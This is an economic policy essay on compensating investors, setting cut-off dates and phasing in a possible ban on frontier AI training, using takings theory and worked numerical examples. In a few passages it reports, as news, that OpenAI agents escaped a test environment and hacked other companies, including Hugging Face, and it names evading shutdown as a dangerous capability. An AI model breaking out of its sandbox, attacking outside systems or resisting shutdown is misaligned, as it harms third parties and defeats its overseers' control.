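In *Regulatory Takings*, Miceli and Segerson (2011) set out a rule meant to keep that protection by charging the government only for bad measures. The state pays the owner's full loss if the measure's benefit is smaller than the value the property would have had with efficient investment, and nothing otherwise. In the developer example, that value is 24. Officials who cared only about their budget would avoid a ban with a benefit of 10, which would require compensation, and adopt one with a benefit of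 48, which would not. Investors who expected this would plan on receiving no compensation for worthwhile bans, and would invest 9.

A court applying this rule to a frontier AI ban would have to decide what the ban was worth, which its supporters and opponents disagree about. It would also have to decide whose benefits count. In the global example, the court would order payment if it compared the investors' loss of 40 with the voters' gain of 25, but not if it counted the whole world's gain of 100.

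### Building until a ban costs too much

Developers can influence the government's decision through what they build. In the earlier example of a developer that overbuilds for protection, each extra billion made a ban slightly less likely. The chance of a ban may instead fall all at once, when the industry becomes too valuable to close. Suppose again that x billion dollars of equipment is worth 8√x if it stays lawful. There is a one-in-four chance that the technology proves dangerous, in which case a ban would be worth 48, and otherwise a ban would be worth nothing.

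A developer who expects no compensation and invests 9 billion makes an expected profit of 9 billion. But if it invests just over 36 billion, its equipment is worth just over 48 billion, and a government that weighs real costs and benefits will not ban the technology even if it proves dangerous. The developer then makes a certain profit of almost 12 billion, so it builds the larger cluster. It spends the last 20 billion only to prevent a ban, since that spending loses money even if no ban ever comes.

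| What the state promises to pay after a ban | Investment | Ban if the technology is dangerous? | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 36 | No | 12 |
| The full lost value | 16 | Yes | 20 |
| A fixed sum of 24 | 9 | Yes | 21 |

The surplus here includes the benefit of the ban, which the earlier table left out. With that benefit counted, refusing to pay gives the worst result, well behind full compensation. A developer who will be fully compensated has no need to protect itself, so it overinvests only to 16, and the government can still close it down. The fixed sum does best because it removes both problems.

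A developer gains by building enough to prevent a ban only if the ban would be worth no more than about 53. Above that, a developer who expects no compensation goes back to investing 9. A ban that prevented human extinction would be worth vastly more than any computing cluster, but the developer only has to build enough to outweigh the benefit that officials recognise. If they count only 25 of the ban's 100 in benefits to the world, a much smaller industry will be too valuable to ban.

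The result also requires officials to notice the loss. They probably would, because lost jobs, falling pension savings and angry power companies affect votes. If they instead considered only their budget, which is called fiscal illusion, and the law promised no compensation, a ban would cost them nothing however much the developer had built, and overbuilding would be useless.

An owner may also be able to reduce the benefit of regulation. Miceli and Segerson discuss work by the economist Robert Innes on landowners who can make their property less valuable as habitat for an endangered species. They note that the threat of an uncompensated restriction can lead an owner to clear-cut a forest early. An AI developer could do something similar by publishing a model's weights. Once thousands of people had copies, a ban could no longer take the model out of use, so legislators would have less to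 gain from passing one. Innes proposes compensating only owners who acted efficiently in this respect. Under that rule, a developer who rushed to publish weights because a ban was coming would receive no compensation.

Another proposal, from the economist Benjamin Hermalin, lets owners keep their property if they pay the government what the public would have gained by taking it. In the model, this works because owners pay only when the property is worth more than the payment. To avoid a ban, a frontier developer would have to pay for the expected harm the ban would prevent. No company could afford the payment if that harm were catastrophic, and a company could buy permission for far too little if officials underestimated the harm.

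### Buying off the opposition

Some governments pay compensation because they couldn't otherwise pass the law. When the British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, it gave slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The owners were well represented in Parliament and had the power to obstruct the law, so paying them helped it pass. The people they had enslaved, who had the best claim to compensation, received nothing.

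Suppose that the ban worth 100 to the world in the earlier example has a 40% chance of passing if developers fight it and an 80% chance if a payment of 40 satisfies them. The world's expected gain is 36 without the payment and about 62 with it, after allowing for the damage done by taxes. The country's own expected gain falls from 6 to 2.4, because the payment uses up most of what its voters would gain. A legislature acting only for those voters should therefore refuse the bargain, even though someone who cares about the whole world should support it.

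Payment might not satisfy the developers. A founder who expects the company to be worth ten times its present price will not regard that price as full compensation, and one who wants to build superintelligence for its own sake may refuse any sum. If companies in the next industry to face restrictions see that the state pays those who fight hardest, they will fight too.

### Whether the state could keep a promise never to pay

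Kaplow's case against relief works only if investors believe that the government won't pay. Few people would sympathize with a large AI company as much as they do with flood victims, but officials might rescue it for fear that its collapse would hurt its lenders, suppliers and customers.

The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show that a formal denial of a government guarantee may do little to prevent a rescue or the expectation of one. Their securities carried statements that the US government did not guarantee them. Many investors assumed that the government would rescue the companies anyway, and in 2008 it did, eventually providing more than $187 billion. Holders of the companies' ordinary bonds got their money back, while shareholders lost nearly everything.

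If lenders expect that kind of rescue, it subsidizes frontier training even though shareholders get nothing. In the earlier example, a bank lends $60 million towards a $100 million cluster and can recover only $40 million after a ban. With a 25% chance of a ban, the bank must ask for about $66.7 million back, before ordinary interest, to break even. If it expects the state to make up its loss, it can ask for $60 million. The shareholders then save about $6.7 million if there is no ban, which is an expected saving of $5 million. A government that wanted its refusal to compensate to affect investment would have to convince the banks, as well as the shareholders, that it would not pay them.

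Companies and officials have mostly discussed public money for AI in the context of commercial failure, not a ban. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a government backstop could help finance the company's chips. She later said OpenAI wasn't seeking one. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because other frontier companies would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

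Sacks's reason would not apply to a ban, because a ban would stop all the frontier companies at once and leave no rival to take over their work. Altman's statement would not bind OpenAI, which could oppose subsidies for bad business decisions and still demand compensation if the state made its lawful business illegal.

Campaigners for a ban have said little about compensation. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It doesn't mention AI companies' losses.

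The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026) that the two companies would be "too valuable to let die" if they failed commercially. They propose turning the companies into public agencies, with no "golden parachute" for executives or investors. Their plan concerns a market collapse, but it suggests how a government could make a refusal to pay more believable after a ban. The government could prepare to keep lawful services running under public control, so that customers didn't depend on a rescue of the shareholders.

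Even so, refusing to pay shareholders may become harder. Schneier and Sanders note that OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. Once pension and index funds hold those shares, millions of voters will have a small stake in whether the state pays.

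## Announcing the ban and fixing a cut-off date

It is easier to defend refusing to pay shareholders after a ban if they knew the rule when they bought. What they knew depends on four dates:

- The first credible signal is the earliest event that would make a well-informed investor take a ban seriously.
- The formal announcement is the day on which people with a realistic hope of passing a ban say publicly what they intend to forbid.
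- Enactment is the day the ban becomes law.
- Entry into force is the day from which people must obey it.

The Sanders and Casar bill was announced on 3 September 2026. Its enactment and entry into force would coincide, because the pause would start at once. The first signal is harder to date, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists several candidates. On 7 April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way of pausing. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. A week later, employees of the leading developers published a letter about slowing AI down.

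### The value of an early warning

Kaplow points out that an investment gains or loses value whenever the chance of a reform changes, even if no reform follows. On his account, investors should therefore respond to the first sign of reform rather than wait for the law. The earlier they learn that a ban is likely, the less they spend on equipment it would make worthless.

The earlier example of the AI developer, whose investment of x billion dollars in equipment yields 8√x billion dollars unless there is a ban, shows what a warning can be worth. Suppose legislators always announce a ban before passing it. The chance of an announcement is one in three, and three out of four announcements lead to a ban, so the overall chance of a ban is 25%, as before. A developer who must invest before knowing whether an announcement is coming invests $9 billion, for an expected surplus of $9 billion. A developer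 who can wait invests $1 billion after an announcement and $16 billion if none comes, which raises the expected surplus to $11 billion. Waiting would be worth less if delay were costly.

If the state promises full payment, the developer has no reason to act on an announcement. It invests 16 with or without one, and the expected surplus is 8. The promise now reduces the expected surplus by 3, compared with 1 when nobody could learn anything in advance.

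Blume and Rubinfeld's argument for compensation as insurance supports warning people early, because those who can't buy insurance can still protect themselves if they have time to sell. It doesn't specify how much notice to give. The employee in the earlier example has $200,000 in other savings, plus shares that would be worth $800,000 without a ban and nothing with one. At a 25% chance of a ban, a diversified buyer would pay about $600,000 for the shares. If an announcement raises the chance to 75%, the price falls to $200,000. Selling then would still be worth about $101,000 to her because it would remove the remaining risk, but she would already have lost $400,000.

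Notice between the announcement and the ban therefore comes too late to protect her from most of the loss. She needs to be able to sell between the first signal and the announcement, while diversified buyers will still pay a good price. Her employer could help by letting staff sell shares during that period. Insurance is unlikely to be available by then. Kaplow expects insurers to temporarily stop writing policies, or to delay the start of cover, if they suspect some customers already know what the government is about to do.

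Michelman asks whether losers can reasonably feel that the state has exploited them, and a warning makes this less likely. He thought that someone who buys scenic land during a public debate about banning development there has a weak claim, because the price should already reflect the risk. But he wanted officials to use this argument with care. He described an official who could not stop construction along a planned highway but spent ten years reminding builders of the plan so that the state could later buy the land cheaply. A legislature that threatened AI companies with a ban for years without ever voting on it would be doing something similar.

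### When an announcement triples the chance of a ban

Suppose an announcement raises the chance of a ban from 25% to 75%. The table shows how much, in billions of dollars, a developer who has not yet built anything would invest before and after the announcement.

| What the state promises | Investment at 25% | Investment at 75% | Expected surplus at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 1 | 1 |
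| Half the lost value | 12.25 | 6.25 | −1.25 |
| A refund of cost | 16 | 16 | −8 |
| The full lost value | 16 | 16 | −8 |
| A fixed sum of 24 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| An exemption for equipment finished before the ban takes effect | 16 | 16 | 16, less any harm the exempt equipment does |

Investment falls by eight-ninths without compensation but doesn't fall at all with a refund or full payment, even though the equipment will probably be useless. A developer who had already built 9 by the time of the announcement would build another 7, which has an expected return of only 2.

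The exemption leads to the same investment as full payment, but the equipment stays in use. That saves something valuable if the ban is a mistake, but leaves some of the danger the ban was meant to remove if it is justified.

An exemption can even make a warning counterproductive. Kaplow notes that companies exempt from a ban on new producers may end up better off than before, because no new competitors can enter the market. If this made exempt equipment earn a quarter more after a ban, an announcement that raised the chance of a ban from 25% to 75% would increase the developer's investment in construction from about 18 to about 22.6.

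The state therefore has to include the rule on relief in the announcement. If it doesn't, investors have to guess. At a 75% chance of a ban, a developer who sees an even chance of full payment afterwards would invest 6.25, instead of the 1 it would invest if it expected no payment. Kaplow mentions a similar problem with the deregulation of American electricity companies, which was a serious prospect for a long time while the relief that would come with it remained unclear.

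All these figures assume that what one developer builds has no effect on whether the ban passes. That assumption is harder to defend after an announcement, because legislators may be watching the industry. A sudden burst of building could lead some of them to act sooner and others to conclude that it is already too late.

### Where to put the cut-off

A cut-off date protects earlier investors without paying people to build after the warning. In the example, promising full payment reduces the expected surplus by 16p² billion dollars, where p is the chance of a ban when the developer invests, so tripling that chance makes the loss nine times as large. The next table applies this formula to developers who start building at different stages, using an invented chance of a ban for each stage.

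| When the developer invests | Chance of a ban | Investment without relief ($ billion) | Investment with full payment ($ billion) | Surplus lost because of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first signal | 1% | 15.7 | 16 | $1.6 million |
| After the first signal | 25% | 9 | 16 | $1 billion |
| After the announcement | 75% | 1 | 16 | $9 billion |
| After enactment, before entry into force | 100% | 0 | 16 | $16 billion |

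In the last row, the developer spends $16 billion on equipment that is certain to be worthless, because the state has promised to pay $32 billion for it. No lawmaker would intend this, but it could happen if the law covered all losses on assets owned when the ban takes effect.

A cut-off on announcement day eliminates the two largest losses. A cut-off at the first signal also eliminates the $1 billion loss, and the remaining relief causes almost no wasted investment. The people it covers also have the best claim under Michelman's theory, because they invested before the conflict with the public was apparent.

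The earlier date is hard to prove. If relief depended on whether the first signal came on 7 April or 21 July, about $200 billion of investment would fall between the two dates, assuming the industry was spending the $700 billion a year that CNBC estimated. Companies would hire experts to testify that nobody took Mythos seriously. *Economic Implications of Takings*, an article in the Vermont Law Review, describes how claimants in American farm policy, where compensation is normal, misrepresent what they had expected and manoeuvre to qualify for payment. A cut-off should therefore depend on a published date and on money already spent, which auditors can check, rather than on what a company says it expected or planned.

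Backdating also does less for incentives than the table suggests. If the state announces in September that the cut-off was 7 April, without having warned that it might backdate, it can't change what anybody bought in May. It can teach investors in the next controversial technology to treat the first signal as the cut-off, but it may also make them afraid of every rumour. Michelman similarly warns that if the state can leave any investment unprotected by claiming later that the investor should have foreseen the conflict, people may become reluctant to invest in many other things.

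Announcement day is easier to prove, although insiders can order chips the week before. The cut-off must also be the date of the first public announcement. If Congress had used the date the Sanders and Casar bill was introduced, companies would have had twenty days to qualify after the sponsors announced it. At the same rate, they could have spent roughly $38 billion in that time. To exclude insiders, the cut-off could be the end of the last quarter for which companies had published accounts before the announcement. That date would be a few weeks or months earlier, and companies could no longer change the record.

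Legislators could also set a cut-off before they agree on a ban. They could pass a short law that denies relief for equipment bought after its enactment if Congress ever bans frontier training. Supporters and opponents of a ban might both back this law, since opponents would lose nothing if no ban came. Michelman's complaint about the highway official would also apply if the law discouraged investment for years without a decision, so it should expire after perhaps two years unless Congress renews it.

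Employees need separate treatment under any of these rules. A company can stop ordering chips on the cut-off date, but staff may go on receiving part of their pay in shares under contracts they signed earlier. The state could protect those shares for the length of the existing contracts, or require employers to offer cash instead. (The date on which the state values an asset is a separate choice from the date by which the owner must have bought it.)

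### What companies could do with the time

Companies can use a warning to finish work that the ban is meant to prevent. With 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a company would reach the American bill's computing threshold in about three days, so a large company could finish a model of that size within almost any useful notice period. A model a hundred times larger would take the same chips more than nine months, so thirty days' notice would help only if the company had nearly finished training it. Notice therefore does the most harm when a dangerous model is already close to completion.

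Companies can also move chips abroad. Take the earlier example of a cluster that cost $100 million and would be worth $40 million after a ban. Suppose it would keep its full value abroad but cost $20 million to move. At a 25% chance of a ban, the cluster is worth $85 million on average if it stays and $80 million if it moves, so the owner leaves it in place. At a 75% chance, it is worth only $55 million if it stays, so the owner moves it. The country then loses the lawful work the cluster could have done, and someone else may use it to train the models the ban was meant to stop.

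Relief can keep a cluster in the country if its owner expects to receive at least $34 million after a ban. To avoid encouraging new purchases, the state could limit this payment to clusters that were in the country before the cut-off and are still there when the ban takes effect. Alternatively, the government could restrict chip exports from the day of the announcement, which costs taxpayers less but requires customs officers to find the chips. According to MeriTalk, the Sanders and Casar bill would have the United States use measures such as export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. However, an export control that begins only when the bill passes would not cover the notice period.

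Developers will also use the time between the announcement and the vote to lobby. A developer with $9 billion of equipment would pay up to $6 billion to remove a 25% risk of a ban, and up to $18 billion to remove a 75% risk. Some of this lobbying could be useful, because companies know things about their systems that legislators don't, and a bad ban deserves opposition. The longer the period is, the more lobbying there will be, both useful and not.

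### Surprise, short notice and a conditional announcement

To prevent all this, a government might try to ban frontier AI without warning. A legislature that debates in public would find this nearly impossible, though a president using emergency powers might manage it. If officials privately put the chance of a ban at 75% while developers still think it is 25%, each developer invests 9 instead of 1, and the expected surplus is 4 lower than with a warning. A surprise also gives the losers more reason to feel singled out. Kaplow describes a related danger when a government seizes capital once and promises never to do it again. Investors don't believe the promise, and the lost investment can eventually cost more than the state gained.

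If news of the ban leaked before the announcement, the first sign would probably be unusual chip orders or share sales in the preceding days. A more serious failure would be a drop in investment in areas the ban didn't cover, such as biotechnology or smaller AI systems, because the surprise had frightened investors there. That drop would take months to appear.

Under a short-notice approach, the government announces the ban and the rule on relief together, and the ban takes effect perhaps thirty days later. The delay gives data-centre operators time to switch to lawful work and officials time to correct drafting mistakes. Officials could watch for a rush to beat the ban by tracking chip deliveries, electricity use at large data centres, customs records and the number of new models released. A sharp rise in any of these would be a reason to bring the date forward. If companies were still asking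 on the last day what the law meant, the notice would have been too short.

A conditional announcement names an event that will bring the ban into force. The trigger could be a capability, such as an AI system that can design its successor without human help, or an incident, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. Companies that think the trigger is close would invest less, while those that think it is far off could carry on. People who disagree about the danger might find this easier to accept than an immediate ban, because they also disagree about whether the trigger will ever occur.

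The July letter from AI employees partly resembles this approach. It asks the US government to help develop the tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary, but doesn't ask any company to slow down now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But it doesn't name a trigger, so an investor can't tell from it what would cause a slowdown.

A trigger has an obvious weakness, which is that the company best placed to detect it may have the most to lose by reporting it. A developer with $9 billion of equipment would lose $24 billion by telling the government that its new system had crossed the line. It could avoid running the test or dispute the result. A mild version of such a dispute arose after the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold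 in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development. Nolan writes that OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode crossed that threshold.

Independent testers and reports from victims would reduce the problem. Hugging Face, for example, detected the intrusion several days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. If outsiders kept finding incidents that developers hadn't reported, the conditional announcement would be failing. It would also have failed if officials redefined the trigger after it had plainly occurred, since no investor would believe the next announcement.

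A trigger also leads companies to take too little care, because a company whose accident closes the whole industry bears only part of the loss it causes. A company that has fallen behind might even welcome an accident that stopped its rivals. Heavy liability for the company that triggers the ban would help, but only if that company could pay.

### Whether investors now expect a ban

All these calculations depend on what investors currently believe, and share prices are the natural evidence of that. In the example, an announcement that raised the chance of a ban from 25% to 75% would cut the value of uncompensated equipment by two-thirds. AI shares did not fall by anywhere near that much after the July letter or the September bill. The reports by Nolan and Axios on the letter, and by MeriTalk on the bill, mention no effect on share prices, though measuring one was not their purpose.

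A small reaction would be hard to detect. Suppose a ban would reduce a chipmaker's value by 40%, and the bill raised investors' estimate of the probability of a ban from 2% to 3%. The shares should fall by about 0.4%, and chipmakers' shares often move more than that on an ordinary day. The effect on the whole market would be smaller still. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to the AI narrative. If a ban would cut the value of those shares by a quarter, the same one-point rise in probability would lower the market by about 0.1%.

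The letter's effect on share prices is hard to isolate because it appeared on 28 July, when many large technology companies publish quarterly results, which can move their shares far more. For the bill, 3 September is a better test than 23 September, because investors had known about it for almost three weeks by the later date. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that depend most on frontier models, only filed to sell shares to the public in June, so a test would have to rely mostly on chipmakers and on technology giants with plenty of other business.

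There are at least three reasons why prices might stay flat:

- Investors may think a ban very unlikely. This fits the July letter, which asked for no immediate slowdown, and the bill, which has little chance in the current Congress.
- Investors may expect a rescue or full compensation. In the example, equipment covered by a promise of full payment is worth the same whether the chance of a ban is 25% or 75%.
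- The price may already reflect the risk. If investors marked AI shares down in April or June, a bill in September told them little that was new.

If investors wrongly think a ban is very unlikely, a clear announcement would prevent a great deal of wasted spending. If they expect a rescue, an announcement will do little until the state convinces them that it won't pay. If prices already reflect the risk of a ban, recent buyers have a weak claim to compensation.

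An economist would need more than one day's prices to tell them apart. If the risk were already in the price, AI shares should rise when a bill fails. A rescue would probably protect lenders more than shareholders, as it did at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so if investors expect one, a developer's bonds should hold their value on bad news better than its shares. Heavy spending on new clusters can't distinguish disbelief in a ban from an expectation of compensation, because in the example a developer invests 16 whether it thinks a ban is impossible or expects full payment.

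The midterm elections on 3 November will offer another test, but a weak one. A Democratic victory in both chambers would help the bill, but President Trump could still veto it until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Whoever wins, informed investors should therefore change their estimate of the bill's chances only slightly. Elections also affect shares through taxes and trade, and prices adjust beforehand as the polls change. If the result is unexpected, it would be sensible to compare that night's share price moves at companies that rely on frontier training with those at technology companies that don't.

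The government could run a better test itself by announcing a rule on relief without announcing a ban. It could say that, if a ban came, it would not compensate anyone for equipment bought after the announcement. If developers then cut their orders, they must have been counting on some compensation. If orders didn't change, either developers consider a ban very unlikely or they don't believe the government.

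## Choosing between an immediate stop, a phase-in and exemptions

A cut-off date determines which investments qualify for relief, but the designer must still choose what form the relief takes. Letting people continue an activity for a while looks cheapest. Hasen (2010), in *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance*, notes that if Congress ended the tax exemption for municipal bond interest, it could protect existing bondholders by delaying the change, phasing it in or keeping the exemption for bonds already issued.

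Kaplow treats delays and exemptions as equivalent to compensation. For any delay or exemption, some cash payment would give the investor the same relief. To a first approximation, that payment would have the same effect as the delay or exemption on what people invest beforehand and on how much risk they bear.

Delaying a tax costs the Treasury revenue, whereas delaying a ban on something dangerous puts the burden on the people exposed to the danger. The delay compensates investors in kind, by letting them continue. Six more months of frontier training could be worth billions to a developer and would not appear in any government budget, so officials prone to fiscal illusion will prefer a delay to a cheque for the same amount. This may help explain why, as Kaplow notes, governments rarely pay cash except when they take property, although delays and exemptions are common.

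Kaplow ranks cash above other forms of relief because it lets the government stop the harmful activity immediately. An exemption lets existing producers continue. He ranks delays and weakened rules lowest because they also allow new producers to enter.

### When it makes sense to leave old assets alone

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, defends some exemptions. He imagines a factory with a safety device that keeps the risk of an accident at 7%. An accident would do $700,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $49,000. A better device would cut the risk to 5% and the expected damage to $35,000, but it costs $20,000. The total of $55,000 is more than $49,000, so the factory should keep the old device. A new factory has no device yet, so it should install the better one.

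The exemption is right because the owner has already paid for a precaution that removes part of the risk. Replacing it would cost $20,000 and prevent only another $14,000 of expected damage. If the owner could sell the old device for $10,000, replacement would cost only $10,000 net, and the exemption would be a mistake. Higher stakes can also make the exemption a mistake. If an accident would do $900,000 of damage and a $22,000 device would cut the risk to 4%, replacement would prevent $27,000 of expected damage, which is more than the device costs.

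Shavell argues that Kaplow and other critics of relief overlook this case. He accepts their objection where companies pay for all the harm they cause, because those companies would replace a device whenever doing so was worthwhile. But where a regulator sets the standard, it can limit exemptions to companies for which the change would be wasteful. The prospect of an exemption can't distort a company's original choice of device, because the law prescribed that device.

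That reply applies poorly to frontier AI. No earlier law capped the size of training runs, so developers chose how much to build, and the prospect of an exemption could influence that choice. Shavell also considers activities that no earlier rule covered. A new rule then does more than slightly improve on an old precaution, so an exemption makes sense only if old assets are unusually expensive to convert. He adds that exemptions should be granted less often because they attract people into harmful activities.

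### Chips, models and unfinished runs

Chip owners have a weak claim to an exemption because they can use their chips for lawful work. In the earlier example, a cluster that cost $100 million keeps $40 million of its value. Most of the lost $60 million is the value of frontier training, which legislators already weighed when they decided to ban that training.

MIRI's draft treaty, presented in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), requires anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep it in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. If inspectors could monitor a weather-forecasting firm's chips on its own premises, the cost of moving them might exceed the benefit, and an exemption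 would fit Shavell's argument.

Exempting small clusters from monitoring would be riskier. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations. At that rate, 200 H100s would take about two months.

Released models have the best claim to an exemption because forbidding their use would burden law-abiding users and remove little of the danger, not because of any past precaution. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained above their ceiling by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many such models, and nobody can recall the copies. The draft therefore leaves these models in use but caps further training at 10^23 operations, a tenth of the ceiling for new models.

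A developer can still switch off a model that customers reach only through the developer's servers. Doing so would disrupt every business that depends on the model, so an exemption makes sense if tests find little danger. Even a model found to be dangerous may not need to be withdrawn if its dangerous capabilities can be removed, just as an old factory can be fitted with a better device instead of being closed. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, the new department would supervise the removal of such capabilities, which include evading shutdown commands.

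A company has a weaker claim for a model it has trained but not released. The training money is already spent, and no customer depends on the model yet. The American bill broadly fits this reasoning, since it would leave released models on sale and bar the release of others during the pause. The Los Angeles Times reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment once the department had written its rules. The owner of an unreleased model would therefore have to wait, but would not necessarily lose everything.

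However, the release date is a crude guide to danger, since an unreleased model may be no more capable than its released rivals. Exempting any model that tests show to be no more dangerous than those already on sale would be more accurate. But regulators would need reliable tests to do this, while they need only a date to apply the bill's approach.

Keeping a model from customers doesn't make it safe if the company's staff still use it. Scher and colleagues point out that once running a model could cause a catastrophe, restricting training is no longer enough. A ban on release therefore needs rules about who may run the model and who guards the weights. The sponsors' press release in the Orlando Advocate calls for monitoring frontier systems at every stage of their life, which would presumably include internal use.

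Having already spent most of a training run's budget justifies taking only slightly more risk to finish it. Suppose a run costs $1 billion in total, and the finished model would be worth $3 billion but might also cause a loss of $50 trillion, a little under half of what the world produces in a year. If the run is 90% complete, finishing it costs another $100 million, for a gain of $2.9 billion, and is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below about 0.006%. If the run is 10% complete, finishing it costs another $900 million, for a gain of $2.1 billion, and the chance must be below about 0.004%.

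The developer can also save the partly trained weights and resume later, so a pause might only delay the run. In the MIRI draft, a country that discovers a run above the ceiling must halt it, and the run can resume only if the treaty's technical body approves.

A developer that lawfully started a training run before a ban might feel entitled to finish it. Hasen argues that the traditional view, under which people may rely on the law in force when they act, is more defensible than economists acknowledge. This is a good reason not to punish the developer for the part of the run it completed before the ban, but a weaker reason to let it finish the run afterwards.

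### How long a delay is worth

Suppose a ban is ready to take effect, and a delay would let companies convert data centres and wind up contracts in an orderly way. The first month of delay saves $15 billion in adjustment costs, the second $12 billion and the third $9 billion. Each month also adds a 0.02% chance of the $50 trillion loss, an expected loss of $10 billion. The first two months save more than they cost, but the third costs $1 billion more than it saves, so the delay should end after two months.

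The next table shows how the answer changes with the probability, assuming that a fourth month would save $6 billion, a fifth $3 billion and a sixth nothing.

| Added chance of the loss each month | Expected loss each month | Best length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | $2.5 billion | Five months |
| 0.01% | $5 billion | Four months |
| 0.02% | $10 billion | Two months |
| 0.025% | $12.5 billion | One month |
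| 0.04% | $20 billion | None |

Nobody can estimate the danger precisely enough to choose between these rows with confidence. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. If that risk were spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 0.08% a month, which rules out any delay even if extinction counts as a loss of only $50 trillion. Someone who thinks the danger is a hundredth as large would allow all five months.

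The calculation should include only the danger that the delay adds. If half of the 0.02% came from foreign developers whom the ban couldn't stop, each month of delay would cost $5 billion and the best delay would be four months. An opponent of the ban might also count the benefits of continued frontier work. If these were worth $4 billion a month to the public and the delay added the full 0.02%, a third month of delay would be worthwhile and a fourth would break even.

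The danger may also grow during the delay. Scher and colleagues argue that waiting lets more chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. If the added chance rose to 0.03% in the second month, the delay should end after one month.

Checking one month at a time works here because each month saves less than the one before. If the fourth month instead let companies finish a conversion that saved $14 billion, the third and fourth months together would save $23 billion for an expected loss of $20 billion, so it would be worth continuing through both.

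By the same calculation, Kaplow's preference for cash is right when the companies' losses are gains to other firms. Suppose the state is determined to relieve companies of the first $15 billion. If that sum is real waste, such as half-finished buildings that nobody will use, a cash payment doesn't prevent the waste. An immediate ban with compensation would then cost society $15 billion plus $4.5 billion in damage from taxes, at the earlier rate of 30 cents per dollar, while a month's delay would cost $10 billion. But if the $15 billion is profit that would move to lawful competitors, the ban with compensation would cost society only the $4.5 billion, which is less than the cost of the delay.

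It may be impossible to put a price on human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is valued at only $1 million, the loss would be $8,000 trillion. A 0.02% chance of that is an expected loss of $1.6 trillion, over a hundred times the savings from the first month.

Some people would refuse to put a price on human survival. They could instead limit how much extra danger a delay may add, however much it saves. In this example, a limit of one in 100,000 would allow a delay of about a day and a half. But a person who thinks frontier AI might also prevent a catastrophe, perhaps by speeding up vaccine research in a pandemic, would have to compare the probability that a delay causes a catastrophe with the probability that it prevents one.

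### Four ways to phase in a ban

A designer can phase in a ban by date, size of actor, computing threshold or type of activity. Kaplow's argument supports an immediate stop over all of these, and cash payments if the state gives any relief. The table shows which theory best supports each design.

| Phase in by | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best supported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Nobody has to value or classify assets | The most dangerous work continues as long as the rest | Michelman, where settling claims would be expensive |
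| Size of actor | Can spare owners who have most of their wealth in one firm | Small firms can buy large runs | Blume and Rubinfeld |
| Computing threshold | Auditors can count operations | Developers learn to do more with each operation | Kaplow, if the state won't pay cash |
| Activity | Exempts only what would cost too much to change | Inspectors must tell activities apart | Shavell |

Scher and colleagues describe a staged alternative to the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for declaring chips. Data centres with the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s would have ten days, those with more than 10,000 would have another thirty days, and smaller ones would follow. This order is practical for inspectors because the largest data centres are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find those with about 10,000 chips.

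Scher and colleagues warn that stages might give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Small clusters, which are the easiest to hide, would also have the most time to disappear. On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100s running unmonitored for forty days could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, fourteen times the ceiling. A single 120-day deadline would give that cluster three times as long, so staging is better for large clusters. For small ones, requiring registration on the first day and staging only the moves and inspections would help. Registering costs little, and any unregistered cluster that inspectors found later would clearly be in violation.

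Phasing in a ban by the size of the developer fits the insurance argument because a small firm's owners may have most of their wealth in it. But a training run that crosses the American threshold would cost an estimated $14 million, as calculated earlier, which even a small start-up could afford. A large developer could also pay a small one to do its training. An exemption for small firms would therefore need a limit on the size of each run, which would make it partly a computing threshold.

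A threshold could start high and fall in steps. Kaplow argues that applying a weaker rule at once is often better than a delay that gives investors the same relief, because the strictest part of a rule usually adds the least benefit, as with the milder laws discussed earlier. Suppose a rule of strength s has a net benefit of 2s − s². Full strength gives a benefit of 1 and 90% strength gives 0.99, so the weaker rule loses 1% of the benefit, while a delay offering comparable relief would lose about 10%. As before, the exception is when the omitted tenth would have prevented the run that causes a disaster.

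A falling threshold must also fall as fast as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If legislators halved the ceiling every year, developers could still train increasingly capable models. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. The draft treaty therefore restricts research into better methods. It also lets the head of the technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency, for thirty days unless the treaty's governing council extends the change.

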